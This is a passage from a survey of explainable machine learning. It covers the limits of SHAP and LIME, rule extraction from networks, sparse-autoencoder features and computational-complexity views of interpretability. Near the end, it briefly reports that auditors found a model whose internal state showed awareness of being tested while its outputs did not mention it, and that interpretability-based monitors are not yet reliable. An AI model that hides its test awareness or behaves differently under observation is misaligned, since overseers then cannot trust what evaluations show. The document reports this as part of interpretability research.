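The guarantee in the theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks might rarely look like models B and D. Bilodeau and colleagues address this objection in two ways. They first consider a family of very simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with the number a drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, the sign of the attribution is wrong for more than a quarter of the models. (The proof assumes that the baseline values average zero, which the statement of the result leaves out.)

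They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image data sets, training ten networks on each. For 20 test cases per data set, they asked whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the correct answers by evaluating the network on copies of the case with the feature moved by up to 10% of its range.

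SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, did much better on some of the tables. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image results are less informative because the tests covered single pixels, and people usually want to know about larger parts of a picture. The table results matter more, because a credit applicant may well ask whether a higher or lower value would help.

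Bilodeau and colleagues propose choosing a specific question first and then testing it directly on the model. A single query, for a patient with low oxygen and nothing else, distinguishes Model 1 from Model 3. Larger questions take more queries. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it would take about 20,000 to find out whether a 5% change in any combination of ten features can move the output by more than 1%. This test would detect over 90% of sensitive models and raise no false alarms, provided the analyst knows a limit on how fast the output can change. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

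### What a reader has to know beforehand

Attributions are easy to interpret if the model is known to be a straight-line formula. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, generalise this point. They start with all the models a reader considers possible, keep those that match the known output, and then keep only those that also match the explanation. An explanation is informative if this last step rules out some pattern of outputs on other inputs. The Shapley values for the 70-year-old are informative in this sense because they reduce 128 possible models to 32.

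The result is different for decision trees with continuous features and no depth limit. For any finite sample of other patients, and any outputs such a tree could give them, some tree produces exactly those outputs and gives the original patient the same SHAP values. Those values depend only on the tree's average output and on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the patient. A deep tree can put each sampled patient in a region small enough to contain no such inputs, then adjust its outputs elsewhere to keep the SHAP values the same.

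A tree with a depth limit of K has at most 2^K end points, or eight for a depth of three. It can't give separate regions to an unlimited number of patients, so the SHAP values do rule out some possible trees. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods. Gradients are informative if the reader knows limits on how steep the function is and how fast its slope changes. Anchors with a precision of exactly 1 are informative even for trees of unlimited depth, but anchors with a precision of 0.95 are not. Collecting any finite number of explanations does not remove the problem.

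This standard is strict in that it counts only what a reader can exclude with certainty. An engineer who has seen many similar networks may reasonably expect a smooth function and be right most of the time, but this expectation does not count. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations are still useful as rough guides for exploring data or debugging code. Their standard is also lenient, because an explanation that rules out very little still counts as informative.

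The theorems matter for the definition of interpretability because a depth limit is a fact about the whole model. Readers need such a fact before they can apply one patient's explanation to other patients, and the explanation does not include it. The useful facts are often limits on size, similar to the limits that rule builders set on the number of conditions.

### Why explanations of one output look simple

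A short explanation of one output can be very accurate, which may make the model itself seem simple. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) compares per-instance and whole-model explanations of the same length. It measures length by Kolmogorov complexity, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes the explanation. It defines an explanation's error as its largest disagreement with the model, taken over all inputs for a whole-model explanation and over a neighbourhood of one input for a per-instance explanation.

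For any limit on explanation length, the average per-instance error is no greater than the whole-model error. This is because the best whole-model explanation can also be used to explain each instance, and its largest error inside a neighbourhood can't exceed its largest error overall. The inequality therefore holds at every input as well as on average. It does not carry over to a whole-model error that averages over inputs, because an explanation can be right almost everywhere and still be wrong somewhere in a particular neighbourhood.

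Model 1 shows the gap if we measure explanations by their number of conditions instead of program length. In this example, an explanation can have at most one condition, and a patient's neighbourhood contains patients of the same kind and of the three kinds that differ in one feature. The error is 1 if the explanation is wrong about any patient in the neighbourhood, and 0 otherwise. No rule with one condition reproduces all of Model 1, so the whole-model error is 1. But five of the eight neighbourhoods have an exact explanation, which is "admit if oxygen is low" in four and "always admit" in the fifth, so the average per-instance error is 3/8.

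If an explanation has to cover only one patient, either "always admit" or "always discharge" will exactly match any classifier with these two outputs, even one with billions of weights. An explanation of a single output may therefore be short because it covers so few inputs, and we can infer little about the model's size from its length.

Rao also states several bounds on the length of explanations, but the proofs do not support all of them. One sound result formalizes Rudin's argument about surrogates by showing that an explanation substantially shorter than the shortest program for the model must differ from the model on some input. However, this guarantees only one difference, which might be on an input that never occurs in practice.

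Rao's upper bound is sound too. It applies to functions whose output changes by at most L for each unit of distance, with every feature between 0 and 1. A grid with one stored value per cell can approximate any such function. If L is 1 and the permitted error is 0.1, the grid in the proof has 729 cells for three features and about 1.1 trillion for ten. Some functions need far fewer cells.

The matching lower bound is false as stated, because not all these functions need long explanations. For example, a model that always returns the same output meets the condition on L and has a very short exact explanation. The proof treats L as the actual rate at which the output changes, but L is only the maximum rate.

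Rao also claims that the length of a per-instance explanation grows only with the logarithm of the neighbourhood's radius. This holds for neighbourhoods small enough that one constant approximates the model accurately enough throughout. For larger ones, the proof divides the neighbourhood into many regions with a constant for each, but does not count the bits needed to store the constants. The claim cannot hold for neighbourhoods of every size, because a neighbourhood containing all inputs would then give every such model a short explanation, and there are too few short programs to describe them all.

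### Which question each explanation answers

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to statistics. An average doesn't describe a whole data set, but it is useful as long as people know what question it answers. By the same reasoning, an explanation of a single output is at fault for not describing the whole model only if someone uses it for that purpose.

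"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, distinguishes trusting a prediction from trusting a model. It states that "local fidelity does not imply global fidelity", meaning that an explanation that is accurate near one input may not describe the whole model. To help people decide whether to trust the model, it proposes showing them explanations of several selected predictions.

A person who has been refused a bank loan also asks about one decision. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, point to Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The EU's data protection law also requires some explanation of fully automated decisions.

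Loan applicants often want to act on an explanation, which requires knowing the model's output for other inputs. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her that $14,000 in the account would have been enough. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that the higher balance will still be enough when she is two years older, and that having more than $14,000 won't count against her. The explanation supports neither assumption, because it only gives the output for a 32-year-old with exactly $14,000.

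Doctors can make similar mistakes with SHAP. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicted heart disease, and among patients similar to a given patient, the older ones had higher SHAP values for age. But when the researchers raised that patient's age and kept everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell. Changing the age can also change the SHAP values of other features, which a plot for age alone doesn't show.

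Günther and colleagues propose "explanation cards", which state where an explanation remains valid. Their card for a small decision tree advises a refused applicant to raise their savings to 100 Deutschmarks. It also states that the advice holds for any higher amount, provided the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that a change of job may alter the result. To write such a card, the bank has to examine how the model behaves for inputs near the applicant's, because the original explanation doesn't contain this extra information.

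Whole-model summaries can be just as unsuitable for questions about one case. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared per-sentence and averaged attributions for features inside a language model, using 100 sentences. The per-sentence attributions better predicted which way the output would move when the researchers switched a feature off. They also seemed better at ranking features by importance, but this advantage disappeared when the comparison included only features that were active in the sentence.

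The table matches some questions about the triage models to the information that answers them.

| Question | Who might ask | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this patient get a bed when one with no findings did not? | The patient | Attributions with that baseline |
| Would this patient go home if their fever passed? | A nurse | One query to the model |
| Do nearly all patients with a fever who are over 65 get a bed? | A ward manager | The precision of that rule, for a stated population |
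| Does the model ever send home a patient with low oxygen? | An auditor | The rules, or a check of every possible case |

A single per-instance explanation can reveal a fault, as it did when it showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting". Showing that a fault never occurs is harder. In Model 1, an auditor can see that every patient with low oxygen gets a bed, because the low-oxygen rule has no other condition and no rule contradicts it. In a black-box model with thirty yes/no features, one of which is low oxygen, the other twenty-nine can combine in about 537 million ways for patients with low oxygen, and a correct explanation for one combination leaves the others unchecked.

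## Can a black-box model be summarised by averages or by extracted rules?

Researchers who want to describe a whole black-box model often start from explanations of single outputs, because software can produce thousands of them automatically. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) notes that scientists tend to simply aggregate these explanations, and that other researchers have proposed doing the same with LIME and anchors.

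### Averaged attributions

The usual SHAP summary is the average absolute value of each feature's attribution. The table shows these averages for Model 1, which admits patients with low oxygen and patients over 65 with a fever. The baseline is a patient with none of these findings, and all eight kinds of patient are equally common.

| Patient's findings | Kinds of patient | Fever | Over 65 | Low oxygen |
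|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, fever only, or over 65 only | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fever and over 65 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Low oxygen, with at most one other finding | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Average over all eight | | 1/12 | 1/12 | 11/24 |

The averages correctly rank low oxygen first, but they don't show how the features combine. Suppose another hospital uses a score that adds 1/6 for a fever, 1/6 for being over 65 and 11/12 for low oxygen. Half of all patients have each finding, so the averages are again 1/12, 1/12 and 11/24. A 70-year-old with a fever and normal oxygen scores 1/3, while Model 1 gives 1. A fever always adds 1/6 to the score, but it changes Model 1's output only for patients over 65 with normal oxygen.

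The averages can't distinguish Model 1 from its opposite. If a third hospital discharges everyone Model 1 admits and admits everyone else, every attribution changes sign but keeps its size.

Keeping the signs would distinguish the opposite model here. But if the baseline is the average over all eight kinds of patient, which is also common, each feature's positive and negative attributions cancel to exactly zero for any model. Researchers take absolute values to prevent this, but lose the direction of the effect. *φ-Table* (2025) criticises the resulting rankings for leaving out direction, uncertainty, fidelity and stability.

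*Regional Explanations* favours Shapley effects, a measure designed for whole models, because its numbers have a clearer meaning. Each feature gets a percentage of the output's variance. In Model 1, low oxygen gets about 69%, and fever and age share the rest equally. The opposite model gets the same percentages, because swapping the two outputs leaves the variance unchanged.

Averages can also hide small groups. Suppose only one patient in 100 has a fever, and that patient is over 65 with normal oxygen. The average attribution for fever is then 0.005, and an analyst might drop the feature as unimportant. But without it, the model would send that patient home. *VARSHAP* (2025) describes a similar problem within each SHAP value. The calculation usually replaces absent features with values from the whole data set, so the SHAP value may reflect a feature's average effect even when the feature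 affects the patient's group differently.

### Choosing cases to show

Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, suggested showing people a few well-chosen explanations. Their method, submodular pick, has a budget B, the number of explanations a person has time to read. It explains every case in a data set and puts the sizes of the attributions in a table W, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. The importance of feature j is

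Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

The coverage of a selection is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of its explanations. The method repeatedly adds the case that increases coverage the most, until it has B cases. Finding the best selection is computationally hard, but this procedure always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

For Model 1, with Shapley values in place of LIME's coefficients, submodular pick starts with the patient who has all three findings, because that patient's explanation contains all three features. No other patient adds coverage, so the remaining picks are arbitrary. A model that requires low oxygen plus either a fever or an age over 65 gives this patient the same attributions as Model 1, but it sends home anyone whose only finding is low oxygen. Submodular pick ensures that a reader sees every important feature, but that isn't enough to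 show how the features work together.

It is better suited to finding features that a model should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on book and DVD reviews by adding ten artificial features that were related to the correct answer in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1% but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. A simulated user distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in the B explanations and chose the forest with fewer untrustworthy predictions. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick did better than every other combination of explanation and selection method. Coverage is the right target for this task because an artificial feature only has to appear once to be exposed.

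### Merging per-instance rules

Rules are easier to combine than attributions because each rule specifies the inputs it covers. *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023) describes GLocalX as a method that builds an explanation of the whole model by merging similar per-instance explanations in a hierarchy.

Merging anchors can recover Model 1 exactly. If anchors must have a precision of 1, four of the five kinds of admitted patient get the anchor "low oxygen" and the fifth gets "fever and over 65". Removing the duplicates leaves the model's two rules.

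With a required precision of 0.7, the anchor for the feverish 70-year-old shrinks to "IF fever, THEN admit". The anchor for a feverish 30-year-old with normal oxygen is "IF normal oxygen, THEN discharge". Both rules apply to both patients, so the merged set needs a tie-break that neither explanation contains. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) makes this objection to an earlier merging method, because per-instance explanations are usually generated independently and may be inconsistent even for nearby cases.

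Merging does shorten the explanation. In an early experiment on a random forest, *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* reduced about 600 per-instance rules to about 50 with comparable fidelity. *CFIRE* (2025) finds groups of features that often appear together in per-instance explanations. For each group, it finds the narrowest ranges of values that contain the relevant training examples and turns those ranges into a rule. The result has the same form as Model 1, a set of "and" rules joined by "or". But the attribution methods that produce the per-instance explanations often disagree, as *CFIRE* acknowledges, so the final rules may depend on which method the analyst chose.

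### Extracting every rule from a small network

Rule extraction skips per-instance explanations. Some extraction methods, such as TREPAN, use only the network's outputs, while others use its weights. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) uses the weights to produce rule lists that match the network on every possible input.

Their method relies on a property of ReLU units, the most common kind in modern networks. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If no unit switches between these two states within a group of inputs, the network's final sum is a linear function of the inputs in that group. NN2Rules divides the possible inputs into such groups layer by layer, then splits the groups by whether the final sum is positive. Each resulting group becomes a rule. The features must have a limited number of values, so Lal and Mithal divided numerical features into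 three ranges before training.

The single unit that reproduces Model 1, with weights of 1, 1 and 2 and a threshold of 1.5, gives NN2Rules only one layer to work through. NN2Rules fixes features in a set order. If oxygen comes first, low oxygen alone exceeds the threshold, which gives one rule with one condition. With normal oxygen, the patient must have a fever and be over 65, which gives a second rule with three conditions. If oxygen comes last, the same unit produces four rules with eleven conditions, because the method has to specify fever and age before oxygen. Lal and Mithal acknowledge that the fixed order breaks rules into fragments, so their rule counts are not the smallest possible.

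The networks used to test the method had two hidden layers of six and three units. The table counts only rules for the positive class, such as "income above $50,000". The pruned lists keep the rules that apply to at least one training case.

| Data | Possible inputs | All rules | Pruned rules | Fidelity, pruned | Fidelity on the network's errors, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
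| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The income network has only 277 weights and constants, but its exact description takes 12,802 rules. Listing every distinct positive case in the training data would take only 1,793. Nobody could learn how the model works by reading the 12,802 rules. An auditor can search them by computer for a forbidden pattern, though software can sometimes check a network for such patterns without extracting rules.

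Pruning the income list to 553 rules lowers fidelity by less than one percentage point. But for nursery admissions and cars, the pruned lists match the network on only about half of its mistakes. Judging from the percentages, these networks appear to have made only 32 and 13 errors on their test sets, so the match rates are uncertain. Engineers debugging a network care most about its mistakes, but these are rare, so a list can fail to match them and still have high overall fidelity.

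When there are only two classes, a rule list that disagrees with the network on a case the network gets wrong must be correct. A surrogate can therefore become more accurate by being less faithful to the network. The pruned contraception list gives a different output from its network for 4.1% of the test cases and is more accurate, at 65.4% against 64.7%.

### NeuroRule

In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) tried to extract much shorter rule sets. They adapted EVOTER, which breeds rule sets by simulated evolution, so that a candidate's fitness was the share of cases in which its output matched a neural network's. They conclude that "black-box AI systems can, in fact, be made explainable".

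Kodavanti and colleagues trained small networks, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, on three clinical data sets covering breast tumours, heart disease and diabetes. The training cases had measurements that were all in the middle of the range, and some of these cases were held back for testing. Cases with extreme values formed a second test set, which they call out-of-distribution. They repeated this with the middle 80%, 90% and 95% of the data.

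Evolution ran for 200 generations with 100 candidate rule sets. In the first experiment, agreement with the network was the only objective. The second added the number of conditions as another objective, and the researchers selected the rule set from each run that was most accurate on the middle cases. They report averages over ten runs. The accuracies below are for the concise rule sets from the second experiment.

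| Data and split | Network, middle cases | Rules, middle cases | Network, extreme cases | Rules, extreme cases | Conditions, one objective | Conditions, two objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 80% | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.759 | 0.925 | 38.6 | 1.5 |
| Breast cancer, 90% | 0.979 | 0.961 | 0.887 | 0.937 | 73.3 | 1.9 |
| Breast cancer, 95% | 0.925 | 0.918 | 0.987 | 0.930 | 64.4 | 2.5 |
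| Heart disease, 80% | 0.888 | 0.893 | 0.777 | 0.848 | 132.4 | 7.0 |
| Heart disease, 90% | 0.880 | 0.868 | 0.744 | 0.831 | 75.0 | 6.5 |
| Heart disease, 95% | 0.902 | 0.885 | 0.719 | 0.844 | 117.0 | 5.1 |
| Diabetes, 80% | 0.749 | 0.724 | 0.692 | 0.698 | 102.9 | 5.8 |
| Diabetes, 90% | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.697 | 0.707 | 101.2 | 13.9 |
| Diabetes, 95% | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.717 | 0.712 | 196.8 | 10.1 |

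The second objective made the rule sets far shorter. For diabetes with the 80% split, the average fell from 102.89 conditions to 5.8, while accuracy on the middle cases rose from 0.720 to 0.724. (Ten whole numbers can't average 102.89, so that figure probably comes from nine runs.) As with EVOTER, the count leaves out the coefficients and powers inside conditions. It also leaves out the weighted vote between rules that apply to the same case.

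Doctors could use rule sets this short in place of the networks. For seven of the nine splits, the rules were also more accurate on the extreme cases. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that short rules capture general principles where networks fit noise. A simpler explanation for the breast cancer data may be that an extreme measurement is enough to identify a tumour as malignant, and rules with one or two thresholds easily classify such cases.

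### Accuracy is not fidelity

The accuracies in that table measure agreement with the correct labels, not with the network. Kodavanti and colleagues also use "accuracy" for agreement with the network, when they define fitness during evolution. If the table used that definition, the network would score 1.000 in every row, since it always agrees with itself. They do not report how often the finished rule sets agree with the networks on the test cases.

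The accuracies do set limits on how often the rules and the network agree. On the extreme breast cancer cases with the 80% split, the rules score 0.925 and the network 0.759, so they disagree on at least 16.6% of cases, the gap between the two accuracies. With two classes, they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 31.6% of cases, the sum of their error rates (7.5% and 24.1%). The rules' fidelity is therefore between 68.4% and 83.4%.

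On the middle cases of the same split, the rules agree with the network 94.7% of the time. The network makes no errors on these cases, so the rules' accuracy equals their fidelity. The rules describe the network well for typical tumours and much worse for extreme ones.

The rules match the network least well where the network makes mistakes. The network is wrong on 24.1% of the extreme cases and the rules on 7.5%, so the rules can reproduce at most 31% of the network's errors on these cases. If a hospital used the network for diagnosis and kept the rules as an explanation, a doctor investigating one of these misdiagnoses would usually find that the rules gave the correct answer and so could not explain the error.

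For diabetes, the accuracies are almost no help in judging fidelity. On the extreme cases with the 80% split, the network scores 0.692 and the rules 0.698, so the two could agree on anywhere from 39% to 99.4% of cases.

A comparison with ordinary EVOTER gives another reason for doubt. Kodavanti and colleagues also evolved concise rule sets from the labels alone, without a network. On the extreme breast cancer cases these scored 0.922, almost the same as NeuroRule's 0.925. Across all 18 comparisons in the second experiment, NeuroRule was more accurate in eight and EVOTER in ten. Nobody would call the EVOTER rules a description of the network, so similar accuracy can't show that the NeuroRule rules are one. (In the first experiment, where only agreement or accuracy counted, NeuroRule did better in 15 of 18 comparisons, so learning from a network may help when nothing limits the size of the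 rules.)

In a third experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues assumed that the original data were no longer available. They generated random inputs within each feature's range, recorded the network's outputs and evolved rules to match them. Accuracy was lower than in the first experiment in 17 of 18 comparisons and the same in the other. They attribute the drop to the rules copying the network more closely where it had little training data and was unreliable. If they are right, greater fidelity over the whole input space made the rules less accurate for real patients.

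The experiments give much stronger support for replacing these small networks with rules, as Rudin recommends, than for using the rules to explain the networks. A replacement only has to predict well. To test an explanation, Kodavanti and colleagues would need to report agreement with the network on typical, extreme and random inputs, and separately on the network's errors, as Lal and Mithal did.

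### Networks with readable parts

Instead of describing a finished network from outside, researchers can build one whose parts are easier to describe. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, did this for tabular data. Their method has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network, whose last hidden layer represents each case as a list of numbers.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of "dictionary features", using as few of them as it can for each case. The aim is for each dictionary feature to have a single meaning.
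3. Retrain the output layer on the rewritten lists, then merge it with the autoencoder's own output layer. The prediction now depends directly on a weighted sum of dictionary features.
4. For each dictionary feature, find the training cases that activate it strongly and learn a short rule that describes them.

The table compares XNNTAB with an ordinary network, a standard decision tree and XGBoost, which combines many trees. The scores are macro F1, which combines precision and recall, gives every class equal weight and has a maximum of 1.

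| Data | XNNTAB | Network | XGBoost | Decision tree | Active features per decision | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.815 | 0.787 | 28.7 | 2.2 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.750 | 0.735 | 33 | 1.8 |
| Credit risk | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.645 | 19 | 2.9 |
| Spam | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.957 | 0.915 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Forest cover | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.942 | 0.844 | 115 | 2.2 |
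| Gestures | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.638 | 0.448 | 32 | 2.8 |
| Cars | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 27 | 2.2 |

XNNTAB performs about as well as the ordinary network on every data set and better than the decision tree, by a wide margin on the gesture data. It therefore loses little accuracy, at least compared with similar networks, though XGBoost is clearly better on forest cover.

Only the last step of the model is transparent, although Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable. A reader can see how much a dictionary feature raises the probability of spam. The network that calculates the feature is still a black box, and the rule attached to the feature is a surrogate for it. In the spam model, the five published rules cover between 31% and 56% of the training cases that strongly activate their features. One of the income rules covers only 24%. The prediction also depends on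 how strongly a feature is active, which a yes-or-no rule doesn't capture. A reader therefore couldn't calculate the model's output from the rules and weights alone.

The rules are short, but one decision can involve many of them. If every active feature had a rule of average length, someone checking an income prediction would read about 63 conditions, and someone checking a forest-cover prediction about 250. Many of the rules also overlap. Three of the income features describe unmarried people with limited education who are no older than 37, 34 and 31 respectively, so an unmarried 30-year-old with limited education matches all three.

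Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that some features the model uses have no rule, and that having many active features limits interpretability. They plan to look for ways to remove redundant rules. The spam model, with about three active features per decision, comes closest to what they want.

### Large networks

XNNTAB's sparse autoencoders come from research on language models, which originally had a much more ambitious goal. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) hoped to reverse-engineer a model's computations, much as a programmer turns a compiled program back into readable source code. They began with simplified models of at most two layers, while GPT-3 had 96.

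Complete accounts are still limited to tiny models. The non-profit Alignment Research Center trains small networks on algorithmic tasks and tries to understand them fully. Hilton (2026) reports in *AlgZoo* that the largest network its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters but did not succeed. Lal and Mithal's income network is between these two in size and can be described exactly by 12,802 rules, but such a description is not what Hilton means by understanding.

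Cammarata is more optimistic, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Many researchers had come to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, and that these must first be separated, for example with a sparse autoencoder. The best-known evidence for this came from the image network InceptionV1, and Cammarata attributes it to faults in that network's architecture and to weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

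Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is correct, researchers can study neurons directly, which would remove a major obstacle, but they would still have to work out how the neurons combine. Each of the three conditions in Model 1 is clear on its own, but a list of them doesn't show that fever matters only together with age, and a large model has far more parts.

Two leading research teams have changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Google DeepMind moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how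 these interact. A complete account proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey also argues that partial accounts have urgent uses. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less about what they are doing. Investigators also need to find out why a model behaved badly in a particular incident, which does not require a description of everything the model might do.

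One tool for such work translates a model's internal state into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns a list of internal numbers into a text description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the text. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped auditors find cases where the model's internal state indicated that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

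Accurate reconstruction is a kind of fidelity, but it shows only that a copy of the model can recover the numbers from the text. A person may still misread the description, and training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful. Each description also covers only one internal state on one input. Anthropic already runs some monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

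## Is a model interpretable if questions about it can be computed quickly?

Averages, extracted rules and dictionary features all give a person something to read. A third definition of interpretability measures how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model, without considering a human reader. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposed this definition. For a given type of question, it counts one class of models as more interpretable than another if answering takes strictly less computation. The definition applies to both rule systems and neural networks, and assumes the computer has full access to the rules or weights.

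### Easy and hard problems

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of its input size, such as the square. Computer scientists usually consider a problem easy if such an algorithm can solve it.

NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" answer, given the right evidence. coNP is the class for which it can quickly confirm a "no" answer, given the right evidence. For example, one discharged patient with low oxygen refutes the claim that every patient with low oxygen gets a bed. A problem is NP-hard or coNP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in that class, and NP-complete or coNP-complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of these hard or complete problems, and most researchers expect that none exists. With known methods, the work can double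 with every added feature.

### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A sufficient reason for an output is a set of features whose values guarantee that output, whatever values the other features take. This is the same as an anchor with a precision of 1. A contrastive reason is a set of features whose values can be changed to produce a different output while the other features stay fixed. The table gives the smallest reasons of both kinds for Model 1's outputs for three patients. Model 1 admits patients with low oxygen and patients over 65 with a fever.

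| Patient | Output | Smallest sufficient reasons | Smallest contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three findings | admit | low oxygen | oxygen and fever; oxygen and age |
| Fever and over 65 only | admit | fever and over 65 | fever; age |
| No findings | discharge | normal oxygen and no fever; normal oxygen and not over 65 | oxygen |

The two kinds of reason are linked, because a set of features is sufficient exactly when changing the remaining features can't alter the output.

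### Trees, linear models and networks

Barceló and colleagues compared decision diagrams, linear models and neural networks, all with yes/no features. A decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches may rejoin. The linear models are single units with a threshold, and the neural networks are made of ReLU units.

| Question about one input | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
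|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k features change the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| If these features are fixed, how many inputs get a positive output? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

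Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, and #P-complete problems are hard counting problems. None of these questions is easier to compute for neural networks than for decision diagrams or linear models, which matches the common view that networks are less interpretable. Neither decision diagrams nor linear models are easier for every question, because counting is easier with diagrams and finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier with linear models.

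Linear models make that search easy because a program can rank the features by weight. Consider the single unit that reproduces Model 1, with weights of 1 for fever, 1 for age and 2 for low oxygen, and a threshold of 1.5. For the patient with all three findings, low oxygen ranks first. It is a sufficient reason because the sum is still 2 when the other two features are set to "no". The same ranking gives the smallest change that sends the patient home. Setting low oxygen to "no" leaves a sum of 2, but setting fever or age to "no" as well lowers it to 1, which is below the threshold.

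Checking one candidate set of features is easy in a decision tree, but no such ranking exists, and the number of candidate sets doubles with each added feature. In a neural network, even checking one set is hard.

Barceló and colleagues also found evidence that deeper networks are harder to explain. Finding the smallest change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if the weights have limited precision and a further assumption about computational complexity holds.

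### Why readable rules can be hard to check

A rule set whose rules all lead to the same output is what logicians call a DNF formula, a list of "and" statements joined by "or". Model 1 has this form, and so does another invented classifier:

- IF over 65 AND fever, THEN admit.
- IF low oxygen AND no fever, THEN admit.
- OTHERWISE discharge.

It takes both rules to guarantee a bed for everyone over 65 with low oxygen, because one rule covers those with a fever and the other covers those without. To confirm the guarantee, a program fixes the age and oxygen features, which shortens the rules to "fever" and "no fever", and then checks that at least one of them applies to every possible patient.

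With many features and rules, this last step means deciding whether a DNF formula is always true, which is coNP-complete. A single patient to whom no rule applies proves that it is not, but proving that it is may require checking every combination of features. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) show that the difficulty remains even when no rule has more than three conditions. Checking a sufficient reason for admission is therefore in the same complexity class for rule sets as for neural networks.

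A guarantee of discharge is easy to check in such a rule set, because the fixed features only have to break one condition in each rule. A guarantee of admission is also easy to check if no two rules can apply to the same patient, because the program can add up the share of possible patients that each rule covers and see whether the total is 100%.

A decision tree has this property, since every patient follows exactly one path. To check whether being over 65 guarantees admission in Model 1, a program can follow all the paths that a patient over 65 could take. One of them leads through normal oxygen and no fever to "discharge", so being over 65 doesn't guarantee admission. The program never has to check more paths than the tree contains.

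Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) found the same contrast for a wider range of questions in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*. Their nine tasks include counting the inputs that get each output and checking whether a feature is ever relevant. All nine are easy for decision trees, but none is easy for rule sets, rule lists, random forests, boosted trees or the two kinds of neural network they examined.

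Part of this advantage comes from the size of trees. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) notes that a program can quickly turn any tree into a rule set by writing one rule for each path that ends in a positive output. The reverse conversion can produce an enormous tree. For example, a set of ten rules with two conditions each, where no feature appears twice, has only 20 conditions, but any equivalent decision tree needs at least 1,024 paths that end in "discharge". Since complexity theory measures computing time relative to the size of the model, a longer description of the same function can count as more interpretable.

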